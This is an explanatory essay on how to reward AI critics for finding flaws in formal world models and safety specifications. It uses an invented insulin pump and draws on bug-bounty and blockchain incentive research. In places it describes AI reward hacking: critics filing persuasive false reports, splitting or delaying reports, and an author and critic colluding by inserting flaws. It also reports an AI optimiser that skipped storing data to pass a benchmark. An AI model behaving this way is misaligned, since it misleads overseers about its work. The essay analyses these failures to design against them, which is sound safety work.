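# Rewarding AI critics for flaws found in world models and specifications

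## World models, specifications and the flaws a critic can report

Some proposals for making AI safe rely on mathematical proof. Someone writes a world model, which is a formal description of the environment in which an AI system will act, and a specification, which is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A program then proves that the system's behaviour meets the specification in the environment the world model describes. If the world model leaves out something that happens in reality, or the specification permits something nobody wants, the system can be dangerous even if the proof is correct.

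AI systems can now write both world models and specifications, so one remedy is to have other AI systems, called critics, look for flaws in them. The AI that wrote a world model or specification is called its author. (In reinforcement learning, "critic" usually means something else, a component that estimates future reward.) Training a critic requires a rule for scoring its reports, and that rule affects which flaws the critic looks for, which ones it never finds and how often it raises false alarms.

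### The guaranteed safe AI design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of the proposal. Its world model predicts how the AI's surroundings would respond to any output from the AI. Its specification states, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A third component, the verifier, produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a proof covering every case. Weaker ones include an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computing time. The AI can be built by any method, and even an uninterpretable neural network can pass.

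A verifier needs a world model to connect what a system does to the harm it could cause. Without one, it can show that a medical device never delivers more than a certain dose, but not that the dose is safe for the patient.

The verifier is the easiest of the three components to trust. Finding a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one, whoever or whatever found it. The world model and the specification are harder to trust. The theorem is that the specification holds for every course of events the world model allows when this AI is in charge. It does not cover a course of events that the model does not allow, however often it happens in hospitals. If the specification is the wrong one, the theorem is still true but of little use.

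The paper gives a bound for one simple case. If there is reason to think that the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A device that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day, so if the model errs once in a thousand steps, the guarantee for one day is only about 75 per cent. That figure is a lower bound, since many model errors do no harm, but even a small error rate quickly weakens the guarantee.

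Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts that anyone could write a good enough model of a complicated world. They argue that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. For systems too complex to model by hand, they suggest that language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that generates possible outcomes with their probabilities. They rate world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide, and such a program could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly somebody audits it.

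Much of machine learning uses "world model" more broadly than for a written program of this kind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey learned predictors, often neural networks, that forecast the consequences of actions in *Towards Safe World Models*. They note that a physics simulator may carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises. A critic can challenge an explicit assumption directly, but to find flaws in a learned predictor it mostly has to search for inputs on which the forecast fails.

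*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions the idea of an AI critic only briefly. It argues that progress in AI should make good specifications easier to write, because AI systems could suggest new ones, critique proposed ones, or generate cases on which two candidates differ. It does not explain how to train such a critic or what to reward it for.

### ARIA's programme and its human auditors

The largest attempt to build something of this sort is the Safeguarded AI programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, launched it in 2024 under David Dalrymple. Dalrymple's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that lets an autonomous system act only within agreed limits. AI "copilots" would help domain experts write the models and specifications. Because the certification depends entirely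 on the mathematical models, Dalrymple insisted that they "must be audited by teams of humans", and that people must therefore be able to read the modelling language.

In November 2025 the programme dropped a planned £18m phase of dedicated machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the needed capabilities by default. He has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. As of late 2026, the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists a total budget of £59m and two strands of work: an open-source toolkit for modelling and verification, and applications in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22m. ARIA cancelled a second round of applications to physical systems such as power grids. Work is due to end in late 2027.

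Ammann still calls for human audit after the change of plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, she argues that as AI does more of the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which are exactly what people need to audit carefully. She wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such a tool would work much like an AI critic whose findings a human judges.

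The call for cybersecurity proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model (the list of what an attacker can do) may omit real attacks, so it also seeks one independent human "red team" to attack every verified system. In each cycle, builders get six weeks, the red team gets one week to break the result, and a week of review follows. ARIA offers the red team a service contract that pays at milestones tied to these cycles, rather than per flaw as a bug bounty would.

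### An insulin pump

An example helps distinguish the possible flaws. An insulin pump reads a patient's blood glucose and decides every five minutes how much insulin to deliver. Too much insulin drives glucose dangerously low. Ammann lists medical-device controllers among the programme's applications, but this pump and its numbers are invented.

The world model describes glucose dynamics: how glucose responds to insulin and meals. One of its clauses might state that with no more than two units of insulin active in the body, glucose falls by at most 15 mg/dL in any five minutes. The specification is that glucose never stays below 70 mg/dL for more than 15 minutes. If G(t) is glucose at time t, in minutes, that amounts to

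for every t, there is some s between t and t + 15 with G(s) ≥ 70.

The verifier must show that the pump's control program satisfies this formula on every glucose curve the model allows. The critic reads the model and the specification and looks for a counterexample, which is a concrete case where the model predicts wrongly or the specification wrongly accepts or rejects something. A checker then decides whether the counterexample is real and earns the reward. The checker may be a program, a measurement, another AI model that grades reports, or a person. A counterexample that the checker has confirmed is called a verified counterexample.

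### What can confirm a flaw

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that can lead to errors in software written by AI agents. The requirement gap is the difference between the recorded requirements and what the people concerned actually want. The model gap is the difference between the model of the environment and the real world in which the software will run. A sound proof closes neither gap, because it doesn't cover what people want or how the real world behaves. The two gaps call for different evidence, and flaws within the documents themselves can be confirmed without any outside evidence. For designing a reward, the most useful way to sort flaws is by what it takes to confirm them.

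**Computation alone** can confirm a flaw when the documents contradict themselves or each other. Suppose the pump's model contains two clauses: glucose falls by at least 5 mg/dL in five minutes whenever more than two units of insulin are active, and glucose does not fall in the half hour after a meal. For a patient who ate ten minutes ago and has three units active, no next glucose value satisfies both. The verifier searches for a curve through this situation that breaks the specification. Because the model allows no curve at all, the verifier finds none and counts the situation as safe. A constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions has any solution, can confirm the contradiction without any information about diabetes.

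A specification can also be trivially true. A threshold of 70 mg/dL is about 3.9 mmol/L. Suppose the author writes the threshold as 3.9, but the model uses mg/dL and glucose in the model never drops below 10. Then every pump passes, including one that empties its reservoir in the first hour. A program can confirm that the specification is trivial by proving it without assuming anything about how the pump behaves.

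A critic can also report that two requirements that should agree do not. Suppose a second draft of the pump's specification forbids four glucose readings in a row below 70, with readings every five minutes. If glucose drops below 70 at minute 1 and recovers at minute 19, only three readings are low, at minutes 5, 10 and 15. The second draft allows this 18-minute low, but the original forbids it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that AI could generate examples like this, on which two candidate specifications differ. The program confirms that the drafts disagree, but a person has to decide which to keep.

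**Observation of the world** has to settle whether the model matches the patient. Suppose a patient goes running with one unit of insulin active, and glucose falls from 120 to 95 mg/dL in five minutes. The model rules out any fall greater than 15 mg/dL, so this one case refutes it. But if each sensor reading is accurate only to within 10 mg/dL, the true fall could be anywhere from 5 to 45 mg/dL, and the model may be right after all. Some transitions can't be tested ethically, such as the drop in glucose after a deliberate overdose, so a critic may be right about a flaw and have no way to confirm it.

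A model that states probabilities is much harder to refute. Suppose the author gives a five-minute fall of more than 15 mg/dL a probability of one in a thousand. A day has 288 steps, so if the steps are treated as independent, the chance of at least one such fall on any given day is about one in four. The run with one unit of insulin active is then a rare event that the model allows for. If a rival model puts the probability at four in a thousand, this one fall still multiplies the odds in the rival's favour by four, but settling the matter takes a record of many steps. Over 35 days the author's model predicts about ten such falls, and forty would be very hard to reconcile with that model. A single report from a critic is a strict counterexample only if the model gave the event a probability of zero, though a critic might still bet against the model's probabilities and win over time.

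Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a probability and the model gives only a range. They propose, for instance, to model people by a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. The pump's model might allow any meal of up to 150 grams of carbohydrate at any hour. A single meal of 200 grams would refute that model. An author can protect itself from refutation by widening the range, but then the verifier can prove less. A model that let glucose jump to any level at any time would be impossible to refute but useless for proving a pump safe.

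Only **human judgement** can confirm that a permitted outcome is unacceptable. The pump's specification forbids lows of more than 15 minutes, but it permits a 14-minute low, one minute at 70 mg/dL, another 14-minute low, and so on until morning. The patient would then be below the threshold for nearly seven and a half hours of an eight-hour night. A program can confirm that the specification permits this curve and that the world model allows it to occur, but a doctor has to judge that it is bad for the patient, because that information is in neither document. The specification can also be too strict. It forbids 16 minutes at 69 mg/dL, which a doctor might well find harmless.

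The specification also sets no upper limit on glucose, so a pump that never delivered insulin could easily meet it. Krentsel and colleagues report a similar real case. An AI optimiser, asked to speed up a data store, made it about six times faster by not storing the data. It kept only a seed number from which it could regenerate the benchmark's predictable test values on demand. The requirements did not include keeping the data that clients give the store, because nobody had thought this needed writing down.

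Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. The exceptions are tightly bounded problems, such as whether an 8-bit adder adds correctly. Adding detail to a model leaves open whether the larger model is faithful. Intent is partly tacit, and people can often judge a concrete behaviour more readily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. If they are right, critics can narrow the gaps but never close them completely. The point about tacit intent also favours counterexamples, since a doctor who would never have thought to write "no repeated 14-minute lows" can reject the glucose curve on sight.

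In the same paper, Krentsel and colleagues warn that adding reviewers who all read the same requirements and model may make the scrutiny more thorough without adding any evidence that these match intent or reality. This seems right about confirmation, but a little too strong about the search for flaws. A critic trained on the medical literature may suspect that exercise makes glucose fall faster, an effect the pump's model omits, and can tell the clinic what to measure. They themselves recommend adversarial reviewers who look for implementations that satisfy the requirements while defeating their purpose.

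The three kinds of confirmation take very different amounts of effort. A solver can settle thousands of reports about contradictory clauses in the time it takes a doctor to read one glucose curve. Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgement and faithful, often costly testing to become the main bottlenecks as software becomes cheaper to write. A scheme that rewards only what a program can confirm avoids both bottlenecks, but it gives a critic no reason to report the 14-minute lows.

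### Scoring a critic

Suppose the pump's two documents contain ten flaws, and a critic files twelve reports. Six of them each describe a different real flaw. The critic's precision, the share of its reports that describe real flaws, is 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent. Its recall, the share of the real flaws that it reported, is 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. The other six reports are spurious critiques, or false alarms. One might wrongly state that the specification lets glucose sit at 65 mg/dL for 20 minutes, when the formula forbids it. A critic can easily do well on one measure alone. If it filed a single report, about the contradictory clauses, its precision would be 100 per cent and its recall 10 per cent.

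Precision can be measured whenever there is a trustworthy checker. Recall is harder to measure because, outside an invented example, nobody knows how many flaws there are. Researchers can estimate it by planting flaws, say by changing a 70 to a 60 in a copy of the specification, and counting how many the critic finds. The result applies to natural flaws only to the extent that the planted ones resemble them, and a changed digit is probably easier to spot than a missing upper limit on glucose. Neither precision nor recall accounts for how much a flaw matters.

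For a trained model, a reward is a number that the training procedure computes from the model's output and uses to adjust its parameters, so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The critic does not own or spend this number as a person would a wage, and need not want it. Unlike a human bug hunter, a model in training cannot look at the terms on offer and decline the work. The reward acts only on behaviour the model tries, so if the critic never reports repeated short lows, a reward for such reports cannot make them more likely.

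If the author is also being trained, its reward can be linked to the critic's. Under an opposed reward, the critic gains when the author loses, and the scheme is zero-sum if the gain equals the loss. Under a shared reward, both are scored on the quality of the final document. In either case, training reinforces whatever behavior raises the reward, even if the designers did not intend it. Reward hacking means earning the reward in ways that defeat its purpose. For example, if the pump critic's checker is a grading model, the critic may learn to write persuasive reports of flaws that do not exist.

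## Theory: paying for each verified counterexample

The simplest way to reward a critic is to pay a fixed bounty for every counterexample that the checker confirms, and nothing for anything else. Whether a particular search is worthwhile then depends on the chance that it ends in a verified counterexample (p), the bounty (B) and the cost of searching (c). On average the search gains

p × B − c,

so it pays only if p × B is greater than c.

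### Where the effort goes

Suppose the bounty is 100 and any search costs 10. A critic reviewing the insulin pump's documents could look for a boundary error, such as a clause that goes wrong when glucose is exactly 70 mg/dL. It could look for a rare interaction, such as a glucose drop that occurs only when exercise, alcohol and a skipped meal coincide. Or it could look for outcomes like the repeated 14-minute lows, which no program can confirm as flaws.

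| What the critic looks for | Chance of a verified counterexample | Average gain at a bounty of 100 | Average gain at a bounty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary error | 0.3 | +20 | +290 |
| Rare interaction | 0.02 | −8 | +10 |
| Flaw the checker cannot confirm | 0 | −10 | −10 |

A human bug hunter mostly gives up time to search for a flaw, while a model in training gives up whatever reward the designers subtract for computation or, if they subtract nothing, the other searches it could have made within the same budget. The model doesn't have to weigh this against the expected reward, since training over many attempts has much the same effect. Training may discourage searches for rare flaws even more than the table suggests. If the procedure compares 16 attempts at a time, a search that succeeds 2 per cent of the time fails in all 16 attempts in about 72 per cent of batches, and those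 batches provide no evidence that the search can succeed.

Many bounty programmes pay more for more serious flaws. If the rare interaction could kill a patient and the top tier pays 1,000, a critic who looks for it gains 10 on average, so a critic with time to spare will do it. But looking for a mild boundary error at the ordinary bounty gains 20, so a critic with time for only one search will choose that. The top tier would have to pay more than 1,500 to change that choice. Tiers also add no incentive to look for flaws that are both rare and mild, and somebody has to judge how serious each flaw is.

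No bounty tier helps with a flaw that the checker cannot confirm, because the bounty is never paid. The designers have to change the checker. If a doctor reviewed the reports and confirmed 40 per cent of those about unacceptable glucose curves, and each search produced one such report, the expected gain from a search would be 30 at the original bounty.

### Several critics

Bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Suppose the boundary error is certainly there, the bounty is 100 and each search costs 10. Each critic that searches has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding the error and an equal chance of reporting first. A lone critic gains 20 on average. With five critics, each still gains about 6.6, but the fifth raises the chance that anyone finds the error only from 76 to 83 per cent. Valued at the bounty, that improvement is worth about 7, less than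 the 10 the fifth critic spends. Most of the fifth critic's earnings come from bounties the other four would have won. Searching for the boundary error stays profitable until a tenth critic joins, and meanwhile nobody looks for the rare interaction.

Human bug hunters behave similarly. In *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021) report that 30 to 40 per cent of bounty submissions are duplicates and that researchers flock to new programmes and easier bugs. Their interviews with the five top-scoring teams in a hacking competition showed that the teams avoided duplicate work by dividing tasks by speciality. Designers of AI critics could do the same by assigning each critic a different part of the world model.

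*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) models how much one person can find. After each find, the probability of another is multiplied by a fixed number β, which is less than one. If β is 0.8, a researcher who has made one find can expect about four more, however long they search. Each bounty would have to be 25 per cent larger than the one before to keep the expected payoff constant.

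In data from 35 public programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne, the expected payoff for a researcher who stayed with one programme shrank as the number of finds k rose. The cumulative reward grew as k^1.40, but the frequency of reaching that many finds fell as k^−1.85. Across all programmes together, the expected payoff grew slightly, which gives researchers a reason to switch programmes. Discoveries in a typical programme declined with time t since launch as 1/t^0.4, and launches of new programmes drew reports away from old ones.

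The number of bugs found in a programme, however, grew with the number of researchers, h, as h^1.10, so twice as many researchers went with about 2.1 times as many bugs. This is a correlation, and large, buggy products may attract more researchers. Maillart and colleagues attribute it to diversity, because newcomers bring different skills and ways of thinking and can find bugs that others missed. They advise programmes to recruit new researchers instead of trying to keep existing ones.

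### Copies share blind spots

Copies of one AI model do not bring different skills, and even different models tend to miss the same bugs. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI coding agents on 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 software projects fixed over 18 months. Other models found only 5 per cent of the bugs that one model missed in all nine of its runs, but 87 per cent of those it found every time. If the models had picked bugs at random within each type, both shares would have been 12 to 17 per cent.

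The agents also found a different mix of bugs from the one the maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19 per cent of the agents' findings and 10 per cent of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code for an input the software was supposed to accept made up 8 per cent of the agents' findings and 18 per cent of the maintainers' fixes. If critics of world models are similar, they will be better at spotting a wrong number in the pump's glucose equation than at noticing that the equation leaves out exercise.

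How much a mix of models helps seems to depend on the models and the task. In a test on 95 known security flaws, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) found that four passes by the best of its small, cheap models caught 65 flaws, while one pass by each of four models caught 68 on average. Ten models with four passes each still missed 11. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly cites a study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The gain was larger in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), where the best single configuration found 160 of the 265 confirmed security flaws that the 24 configurations found between them.

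Changing the method may help more than changing the model. *PBT-Bench* (2026) measured how many of 365 bugs AI agents found reliably. The best agent, prompted to state general properties of the code and test them on many generated inputs, found 87 per cent. The same model without that prompt found another 30 bugs, raising the combined total to 95 per cent. All the other configurations together, including this one, could add only 46.

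Shared errors about the world are a particular worry for world models. If the author wrongly believes that exercise hardly affects glucose, the critic may well believe it too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

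### What silence is worth

Users of a world model care about the flaws a critic reports, but they also need to know how far to trust a document when the critic reports none.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the pump's specification has a serious flaw, and that a critic which searches properly finds such a flaw 80 per cent of the time and raises no false alarms. The critic misses a flaw in 4 per cent of all cases, and there is no flaw in 80 per cent, so if it reports nothing, the chance of a flaw is 4 out of 84, or 4.8 per cent. If it searches only half the time, it misses a flaw in 12 per cent of all cases, and the chance of a flaw after silence is 12 out of 92, or 13 per cent. If it never searches, the chance stays at 20 per cent. Someone who knows only that the critic reported nothing cannot tell which of these figures applies.

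If a second critic also reports no flaw, the 4.8 per cent falls to about 1 per cent if the two critics' errors are independent, but stays at 4.8 if they have exactly the same blind spots. Even repeated independent readings can miss a flaw. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) calculates that twenty readings miss a flaw 36 per cent of the time if each has a 5 per cent chance of catching it, and 98 per cent of the time if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

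The same paper examined the failures in a set of programs that repeated AI audits had never flagged. Two AI raters judged that most of these failures involved behavior the specification had left undecided. One rater gave the same answer on only 7 of 11 repeated items, so the exact share is uncertain. But if the result generalizes, a critic's failure to report a flaw is weakest as evidence that the specification has no gaps.

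### The verifier's dilemma

Searching also becomes unprofitable when authors make fewer mistakes. With the same bounty of 100, search cost of 10 and detection rate of 80 per cent, a critic gains 6 on average per search if 20 per cent of documents contain a flaw, but loses money if fewer than 12.5 per cent do. If only 1 per cent are flawed, the bounty has to exceed 1,250. Once critics stop searching, authors can become careless again without anyone noticing.

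Writers on blockchains call this the verifier's dilemma. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain, and its security depends on participants checking one another's work, often without pay. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) describe Truebit, a system in which a "solver" performs a computation for a fee and "verifiers" check the answer. They argue that paying verifiers to check gives them no reason to check properly, and that paying them for errors works only if they expect errors to exist.

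*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proves a formal version of this dilemma. If verifiers can report only "success" or "fail", and honest checking costs anything, no payment rule makes it a stable outcome for everyone to always be honest, because when nobody cheats, a verifier saves money by reporting success without checking. A second theorem shows that for any fixed reward for catching cheats, there is a rate of cheating so low that the verifier's best strategy is not to check. The remaining stable outcomes can include some cheating and only occasional checking, like the critic that searches half the time.

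The effect can be small in practice. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) concluded that it mattered little at the time on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, but would matter more as the limit on the size of each block of transactions rose.

Unlike a blockchain verifier, an AI critic whose training has ended will not search less just because authors have improved. Its habits come from the documents it trained on, and the designers can make sure that enough of those contain flaws. The dilemma returns if the critic keeps learning from real drafts or learns to tell them from training drafts.

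### Planted flaws

Teutsch and Reitwießner respond to the dilemma by creating errors on purpose. About one Truebit task in a thousand has a "forced error". The solver prepares a correct and an incorrect answer and publishes a digital fingerprint of each, so it cannot change them later. A random draw that the solver could not have predicted then determines which answer it must submit. A verifier who challenges a forced error wins a jackpot, and the solver reveals the correct answer so the customer still receives it.

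The jackpot has to be large. If a check costs 10 and always catches an error, and one task in a thousand contains an error, the jackpot must exceed 10,000. If a tenth of the tasks contain errors, it must exceed 100. In both cases the average payout per task must exceed 10, the cost of the check. Planted flaws do not make checking cheaper, but they make it hard to collect the money without checking. Truebit's designers expected to charge customers 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation to fund verification.

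*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) applies the idea to bug bounties. In its model, researchers join a programme if their expected prize exceeds their private cost of searching, and everyone who joins has a fixed chance of finding each bug. A single planted bug, made as easy as possible to find, strengthens incentives as much as any number of planted bugs could. In one example, two researchers can choose to search for a real bug that has a 50 per cent chance of existing. If it exists, each researcher who searches has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. When the prize budget is tight, adding a planted bug raises the chance that someone finds the real one, if it exists, from about 12 to 21 per cent.

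This result assumes that everyone who searches looks for everything at once. An AI critic could learn to find the easy planted flaw and stop. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, a paper on checking that someone really trained a machine-learning model, raises a similar concern. If a planted fake is wrong at every stage, a verifier can expose it by checking just one. The paper's scheme hides harmless deviations, or "flags", in random stages of every training run and pays for each one found, so a verifier earns more by checking all the stages assigned to it. For the pump, this suggests planting several flaws of varying difficulty in each copy the critic receives, and removing them before the document reaches the verifier.

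Critics may also learn to recognise planted flaws, or the documents that contain them. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) considers blockchain systems that accept transactions unless someone objects. It points out that if only certain participants make deliberate mistakes, checkers may inspect only those participants' work. Information about planted flaws could also leak. For example, a Truebit solver could announce that its task has no forced error, so that verifiers skip it and a real error gets through. Truebit's designers later decided that they would then cancel the solution, destroy half the solver's deposit and give the other half to whoever reported the leak.

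Designers can also use planted flaws to reward a critic for looking for kinds of flaws that a program could not otherwise confirm. Suppose they delete a clause that forbids repeated short lows. If the critic reports that the clause is missing, a program can confirm the report by matching it against the designers' list of planted flaws. The critic then has a reason to look for missing clauses in general, though a doctor still has to judge any it reports that the designers didn't plant.

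Peer prediction is another way to pay for reports that nobody can confirm directly. It scores each report by comparing it with other reports. *It Takes Two* (2024) presents a version for blockchains in which an honest verifier can expect to earn at least the cost of checking. If the verifiers are copies of one model, though, such a scheme could reward them for agreeing on shared mistakes.

### Estimating what remains

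Software engineers have long used planted flaws to estimate how many real ones remain, a method called fault seeding. Suppose the designers plant 20 flaws in the pump's documents, and the critic reports 18 of them along with 9 real flaws. It caught 90 per cent of the planted flaws. If it catches real flaws at the same rate, there are about 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 real flaws, so about one is undiscovered.

If the planted flaws are easier to find, and the critic catches only 45 per cent of the real ones, then the 9 it reported come from a total of about 20, and 11 remain. Small samples add to the uncertainty. Even if planted and real flaws are equally hard to find, catching 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, two identically designed runs found 15 and 20 of the same 24 planted defects.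 With 9 real flaws reported, the estimated total would be about 14 at the first run's catch rate and about 11 at the second's.

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between independent inspectors' findings, without needing planted flaws. If one critic finds 8 flaws, another finds 6, and they have 4 in common, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If two copies of a critic find the same 8 flaws, the estimate is 8, which implies that none remain undiscovered. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) objects to counting defects at all, because users need to know how likely they are to run into an undiscovered one. Ten undiscovered flaws that affect one patient in a million may matter less than one that affects every patient who exercises.

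### Ways to collect more bounties

A critic can earn more from one flaw by splitting it into many reports. If the pump's model leaves out exercise, every run a patient goes on may yield another verified counterexample, and fifty of them would earn the critic 5,000 for one missing clause. The usual remedy is to pay once for each underlying cause. Paina and colleagues count two findings as the same bug if fixing the cause of either would also fix the other. Their AI judge found about 98 per cent of the matches that experts had confirmed, with almost no false matches. Designers could also correct the document and pay only for reports that still hold afterwards. This works only if the correction is general, because an author that patches one patient's run at a time leaves the other 49 reports valid.

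Truebit faces a related problem, since one verifier can pose as several and claim the same jackpot more than once. It caps the total payout for k claims on one forced error at J/2^(k−1), where J is the jackpot for a single claim. With a jackpot of 100, one claim earns 100, two earn 50 in total and three earn 25 in total, so a verifier loses money by adding identities. But an attacker willing to lose money can file a hundred claims and reduce everyone's payout to almost nothing, which may drive honest verifiers away.

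A critic may also delay reporting a flaw if it expects to earn more later. Maillart and colleagues describe a proposal by the security economist Andy Ozment in which the bounty rises until someone reports a bug, and only the first report earns it. Suppose the bounty starts at 100 and rises by 5 a day. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the same flaw each day, waiting a day means an expected loss of about 10 for a gain of 5, so the critic should report at once. If the chance is 2 per cent, it should wait about a month, until the bounty reaches 250. With no rival, it has no reason to report while the bounty keeps rising. A flat bounty removes this incentive, although a critic whose earnings are capped each round might still save flaws for the next. Designers could refuse to pay for any flaw that was already in a draft the critic had passed, but then the critic would earn nothing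 for finding flaws it had honestly missed.

The most damaging possibility is that the author inserts a flaw, the critic reports it, and they share the bounty. Truebit prevents this by requiring a deposit from the solver and giving challengers at most half of it when they expose an unforced error. If the author loses 200 and the critic gains 100, the pair is 100 worse off. A verifier can also collude by keeping quiet about cheating, which calls for more checking. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* has five verifiers vote on each stage, and a dishonest stage has a one in two chance of being caught if all five are honest. If two of them collude with the cheat, the chance drops to one in eight, and the scheme needs four times as many checks.

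The same problem may arise in AI training, even though the models have no money to share. If one model plays both author and critic and training adds up the rewards, inserting flaws that it can easily find raises its total, and training will reinforce the habit without any agreement between the two roles. As in Truebit, the remedy is to make the author's loss from a verified flaw larger than the critic's gain.

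## Theory: penalties for false alarms and bets against the model

If a critic earns a bounty for each verified counterexample and loses nothing for a false alarm, it gains by reporting every suspicion, however slight. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) prove a version of this for bug bounties in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*. In their model, hunters divide their time between looking for possible flaws and checking whether they are real. If the programme has no policy against invalid reports, a hunter does best to skip the checking and submit everything.

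### The reporting threshold

The obvious remedy is a fine for each report that the checker rejects. Suppose the bounty is b, the fine is f, and the critic's confidence that the checker will confirm a suspicion is q. On average, reporting the suspicion earns

q × b − (1 − q) × f,

and silence earns nothing, so the critic should report only if

q > f / (b + f).

The threshold is 0.5 when the fine equals the bounty and 0.9 when the fine is nine times the bounty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same arithmetic for tests of language models. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would score zero. Most existing tests in effect set t to zero, so guessing is the best policy.

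A fine also gives the critic a reason to test a suspected flaw before reporting it. Suppose the bounty is 100, the critic is 40 per cent confident that the flaw is real, and a simulation costing 10 would settle whether it is. Without a fine, reporting at once earns 40 on average and running the simulation first earns 30, so the critic leaves the testing to the checker. With a fine of 20, reporting at once earns only 28, so running the simulation first is better.

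The trouble is with true suspicions that are hard to prove. The confidence that matters is the chance that the checker confirms the report, which may be far lower than the chance that the flaw is real. Here are four suspicions about the insulin pump's world model, with invented probabilities and a bounty of 100:

| Suspicion | Chance it is real | Chance of confirmation if real | Chance of a bounty | Largest fine at which reporting pays |
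|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clauses contradict each other | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 9,900 |
| Exercise makes glucose fall faster than the model allows | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 257 |
| Alcohol and a skipped meal together delay recovery from a low | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 43 |
| Glucose falls faster than modelled after a large overdose | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 5 |

A penalty of 100 stops the critic from reporting the alcohol and overdose flaws. At 900, it reports only the contradictory clauses, which a solver could have found. The overdose flaw is as likely to be real as the exercise flaw, but no clinic can ethically test it, so even a penalty of 5 stops the critic from reporting it. Designers could penalize only the reports that the checker refutes, and not those it leaves unresolved. The critic would then lose little by reporting the overdose flaw, but it could also fill the queue with claims that nobody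 can test.

### How large the fine should be

The right threshold depends on how much a missed flaw costs compared with a check. Suppose finding a real flaw saves V and examining a report costs K. A report with a chance q of being confirmed is worth examining if q × V is greater than K, so the threshold should be K/V. If a check takes an hour of a doctor's time, which costs 50, and a missed flaw costs 5,000, the doctor should read any report with more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. With a bounty of 100, a fine of about 1 sets that threshold. A fine equal to the bounty sets the threshold at 50 per cent, which makes sense only if a missed flaw costs twice as much as a check, and that is unlikely for a medical device.

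Scarce checking time can justify a higher threshold. If 200 reports arrive each week and the doctor can read only 20, reading one means leaving another unread. If the twentieth most promising report has a 15 per cent chance of being right, the threshold should be about 0.15, but it would change whenever other critics sent better or worse reports.

Laszka and colleagues mention a simpler scheme, proposed by the security researcher Stuart Schechter, that charges testers the cost of processing each report, valid or not. With a bounty of V and a fee of K, a critic reports exactly when q exceeds K/V. They object that the fee would keep many hackers from submitting anything, and note that nobody has adopted the scheme. This objection is weaker for a model in training, which cannot decline to take part.

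It is less clear that an AI critic would settle at the intended threshold. If only 30 per cent of its early reports are right and the fine for a false alarm equals the bounty of 100, the critic loses 40 per report on average. Unless its confidence already separates good reports from bad ones, training may teach it to stop reporting before it learns to tell them apart. Starting with a small fine and raising it would reduce that risk.

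Stating the threshold in the instructions may not be enough either. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B, given no threshold, did use its confidence to decide whether to answer, and tended to stop answering once it fell below about 39 per cent. But when the researchers set explicit thresholds, behaviour followed them only partly, with one extra percentage point of confidence offsetting about 0.66 points of threshold.

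### Deposits, caps and proof requirements

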